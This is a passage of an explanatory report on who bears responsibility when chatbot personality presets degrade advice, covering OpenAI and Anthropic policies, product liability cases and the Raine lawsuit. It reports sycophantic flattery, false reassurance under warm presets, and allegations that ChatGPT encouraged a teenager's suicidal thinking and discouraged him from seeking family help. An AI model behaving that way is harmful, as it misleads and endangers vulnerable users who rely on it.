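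Because the rule on uncertainty is only a guideline, a user's choice of tone could override it without the user meaning to. A confident or soothing persona might drop the "probably" from "This is probably harmless", which could turn an honest guess into false reassurance. The higher-ranking rule on medical advice should prevent some of these errors, but people also ask for advice about their relationships and careers, which that rule doesn't cover.

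OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This would rule out a preset designed to mislead, but not a Friendly prompt that accidentally made answers less accurate, which is the more likely problem, judging by the experiments on warmth. Still, the company says it treats it as a serious bug when training accidentally teaches a model to break the Model Spec. By that standard, OpenAI is at fault even when nobody intended the violation.

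Outsiders can check some of this using 596 test prompts that OpenAI has published, which cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. That is fewer than three prompts per point, so they could expose a preset that plainly broke a rule but would probably miss a small difference between Friendly and the default.

### One character with an adjustable tone

Anthropic trains its Claude models to have a single character. Under the constitution it released in January 2026, Claude should adapt its tone to the setting and play other roles on request, while keeping the same underlying values and personality. Users can ask for harsh feedback without diplomatic softening.

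Anthropic differs from OpenAI only in degree. It added a choice of writing styles, such as Concise and Formal, to the Claude app in 2024. In a post on Claude's character that year, it left open whether AI models should have one coherent character or be more customizable. Businesses that build products on Claude can also give it their own persona, which again raises the problem of many hands.

It is easier to see who is responsible for a fault when an AI has a single character. If Claude flatters someone who didn't ask for flattery, the user hasn't picked a persona that could be blamed, and the character is Anthropic's. If a user asks for bluntness, their own words are better evidence of what they wanted than a click on "Candid".

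A single character can still fail, and a fault in it can reach every user, as ChatGPT's flattery did in April 2025. It also offers less to people whose tastes differ from the company's, unless they know how to ask for something else.

OpenAI can share control of a persona with users and remain just as responsible for it, if the company treats the choice of a preset as permission to change only the tone. A user who picked the Cynical preset would then have little reason to complain about ordinary sarcasm but could still fairly complain about a false answer. OpenAI already tells users on its help page that a personality doesn't change the safety rules. It could add that if a personality makes the advice worse, the company is at fault and users should report the problem.

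## What product law and lawsuits say about user-selected settings

A company that accepts blame on a help page doesn't necessarily owe anyone compensation. That depends largely on product liability, the law on harm caused by defective products. In the United States this is mostly state law, and courts are still working out how it applies to chatbots.

### How product law treats the user's part

Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three grounds for such a claim: a manufacturing defect, a design defect and a failure to warn. If a preset gave worse advice to everyone who selected it, the defect would be in its design.

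New York courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and cost. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, a 2019 ruling of the state's highest court, Chief Judge DiFiore lists seven factors for a jury to consider. Two are whether the injured person could have avoided the injury by using the product carefully and how aware they were of the danger. The others include how likely the product is to cause injury and whether a safer design was available.

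A menu of presets could count against the developer on that last factor. Suppose ChatGPT endorses a user's dangerous mistake under Friendly but corrects it under Candid. The user's lawyer could present Candid as proof that a safer design was feasible, and ask why OpenAI hadn't built the correction into Friendly too.

In California, where families have brought many of the suits against OpenAI, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The first test covers any use that the manufacturer intended or could reasonably have foreseen, so a developer could hardly argue that choosing a personality from its own menu is misuse.

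Manufacturers in California must also warn of dangers they knew about or could have discovered with the science of the time. The experiments on warm models make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have known a friendly tone might reduce accuracy, although none of them tested ChatGPT's presets. A general reminder to check important facts may not be an adequate warning if one setting produces more errors than the others.

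Under comparative fault, a court reduces an injured person's compensation by their share of the blame. A user who ignored a clear warning might recover less, but the developer would still have to pay for its own share.

### The school bus without an alarm

New York's rule on safety features that a buyer declined comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). In September 1988, a school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver for Huntington Coach, in the company's parking yard and severely injured her. Thomas, the manufacturer, had offered an alarm that sounded automatically when the driver shifted into reverse. Huntington had declined it because neighbours might complain about the noise, and told its drivers to sound the horn instead.

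Scarangella argued that the alarm should have been standard. The court held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer is "thoroughly knowledgeable" about the product and its use, and actually knows that the feature is available.
2. The product has normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in the uses the buyer has in mind.

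When all three are true, the buyer can judge the risk better than the manufacturer, so the buyer's considered decision excuses the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to show that it meets the conditions. The New York Appellate Division confirmed this in *Beemer v. Deere & Co* (2005), when it rejected a tractor maker's argument that it had done enough.

Applying the rule to a preset requires deciding which safety feature is missing. A warm preset such as Friendly might lack a stronger tendency to correct the user, while a blunt one such as Cynical might lack the default's gentler manner.

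| Condition | Bus without an alarm | Friendly gives false reassurance | Cynical mocks someone in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company ran buses and knew about the alarm | The user knows the tone, but probably not its effect on accuracy | The user expects teasing, but not in a crisis |
| Safe normal uses | Driving, and reversing with a horn | Drafting an email | Fixing code |
| Ability to weigh the risk | The company knew its own yard and drivers | Poor for medical questions | Good for everyday chats, poor for a future crisis |

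A developer could easily meet the second condition, but would struggle with the other two. The first requires that the user actually knew about the safer option, so being able to find it on a settings page wouldn't be enough. For the third, the developer would have to show that the user could judge the risk in their intended uses. That would be harder than it is for a bus, which a company buys for a known purpose, because a preset applies to whatever the user later brings up.

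The developer could reply that changing a preset is free and takes seconds, whereas fitting an alarm costs money. That makes it fairer to expect users to change a tone they dislike. But an easy switch doesn't help a user who doesn't know the friendly answer is wrong.

The rule works much better for a business that builds its own service on a developer's model. In *Fasolas*, a man rented a small loader and died when a tree entered its open cab. The manufacturer sold an optional door kit for about $800 to $1,000, but the rental company had bought the loader without it. The lower courts refused to apply the *Scarangella* rule to a product sold for rental, and a jury awarded $1 million. New York's highest court ordered a new trial on the manufacturer's liability. DiFiore explained that the buyer doesn't have to be the person at risk, and that a rental company might be able to judge the danger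 by controlling who rented the machine and for what.

A bank that chose a cheerful persona for its customer service chatbot after seeing test results for each option might likewise be a knowledgeable buyer. Responsibility would then move from the developer to the bank, not to the bank's customers. This is only an analogy, and New York's rule doesn't bind the California judges hearing most of the families' cases.

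### The Raine family's complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's first menu of personality presets about four months after Adam's death, so the case concerns the design of GPT-4o rather than a preset he had chosen.

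The family's *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o "features intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency", including a memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, and heightened sycophancy that affirmed the user's emotions. It also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from turning to his family.

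The complaint also argues that a safer design already existed. Until May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content about self-harm under OpenAI's guidelines. Under the new guidelines, it was supposed to let users feel heard and not end the conversation. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations.

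Some of the evidence concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The model had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but scored 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. If a court accepted that this was a failure of testing, developers would have reason to test each preset in long conversations too.

The family's lawyers treat user choice as part of the problem. They criticise a February 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec for putting more emphasis on users' ability to "customize the tool according to their needs". They also cite an October 2025 post in which Altman promised a new version of ChatGPT that could act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". They present this as further evidence that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. A court may not agree, but plaintiffs can use a company's offer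 of choice as evidence against it.

### OpenAI's answer and the argument from misuse

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

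In its answer, OpenAI also argued that if using ChatGPT had caused the harm, the cause was Adam's "misuse" and his unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable or improper use. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that OpenAI pointed to its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that OpenAI said Adam had deliberately worked around its safeguards. The company's defences also included comparative fault, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*.

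The family's complaint calls Adam's use reasonably foreseeable and quotes Altman acknowledging that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". If OpenAI knew this, it will have a harder time persuading a jury that it couldn't have expected a distressed teenager to confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI has a better argument about causation, because the family must show that the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

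OpenAI's argument about misuse would be much weaker in a case about a preset, because selecting one breaks none of the company's rules.

OpenAI has also disputed its responsibility for what users do to other people. In a Florida case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Because that argument concerns a user's crime, pointing to the user's choice of tone would add little to it.

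### Where the cases stand in December 2026

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge granted a request in February 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against the company. *Raine* is part of that proceeding. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the company could be held legally responsible.

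In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with the state cases and did not decide who was at fault.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* comes closest to a dispute over a personality that the user selected. It concerned Character.AI, which lets people choose among many characters, including some that other users wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of design defect and failure to warn to proceed, although the teenager at the centre of the case had chosen which characters to talk to. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties later settled, so the court never decided how much the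 choice mattered.

Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* established. According to Mondaq, whether the chatbot was a product is still an open question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reads the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than ideas or expression. The distinction between design and expression could decide a case about a preset. A developer could argue that a soothing sentence is expression, while an injured user could argue that the system prompt and reward signal that produced it are parts of the design. The user's argument seems stronger if the same fault appears in many conversations.

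### What regulators ask for under every setting

State attorneys general have treated sycophancy as a fault for developers to fix. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, allow independent audits and notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones. The letter did not create new law, but a company that received it would find it hard to claim later that it was unaware of the risk.

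Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

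These cases depend largely on what a company told the public. OpenAI's statement that a personality doesn't change ChatGPT's safety rules could therefore matter in a future case. If a preset did weaken those rules, the statement would be misleading even if the user had freely chosen the preset.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a general assistant. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. The law does not directly prohibit flattery, but it has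 no exemption for a personality the user selected.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, and it recognises medically recognised damage to psychological health as a form of harm. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. Developers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control, which could include an update that made an existing preset more sycophantic.

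The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, but a company can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to that person. A warning beside a preset might therefore help show what the user knew, but a clause making the user responsible for the result would not protect the developer. Developers may have a better defence in the directive's preamble, which excludes information from the definition of a product, so a company could argue that bad advice from a chatbot is information rather than a fault in the software.

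None of these laws or rulings has reduced an AI developer's legal duty because users could choose the AI's personality. The *Scarangella* rule shows how such a choice could reduce that duty, but a person choosing a tone would rarely meet the rule's conditions. At most, a clear description of a preset might help a developer in a dispute about the tone itself.
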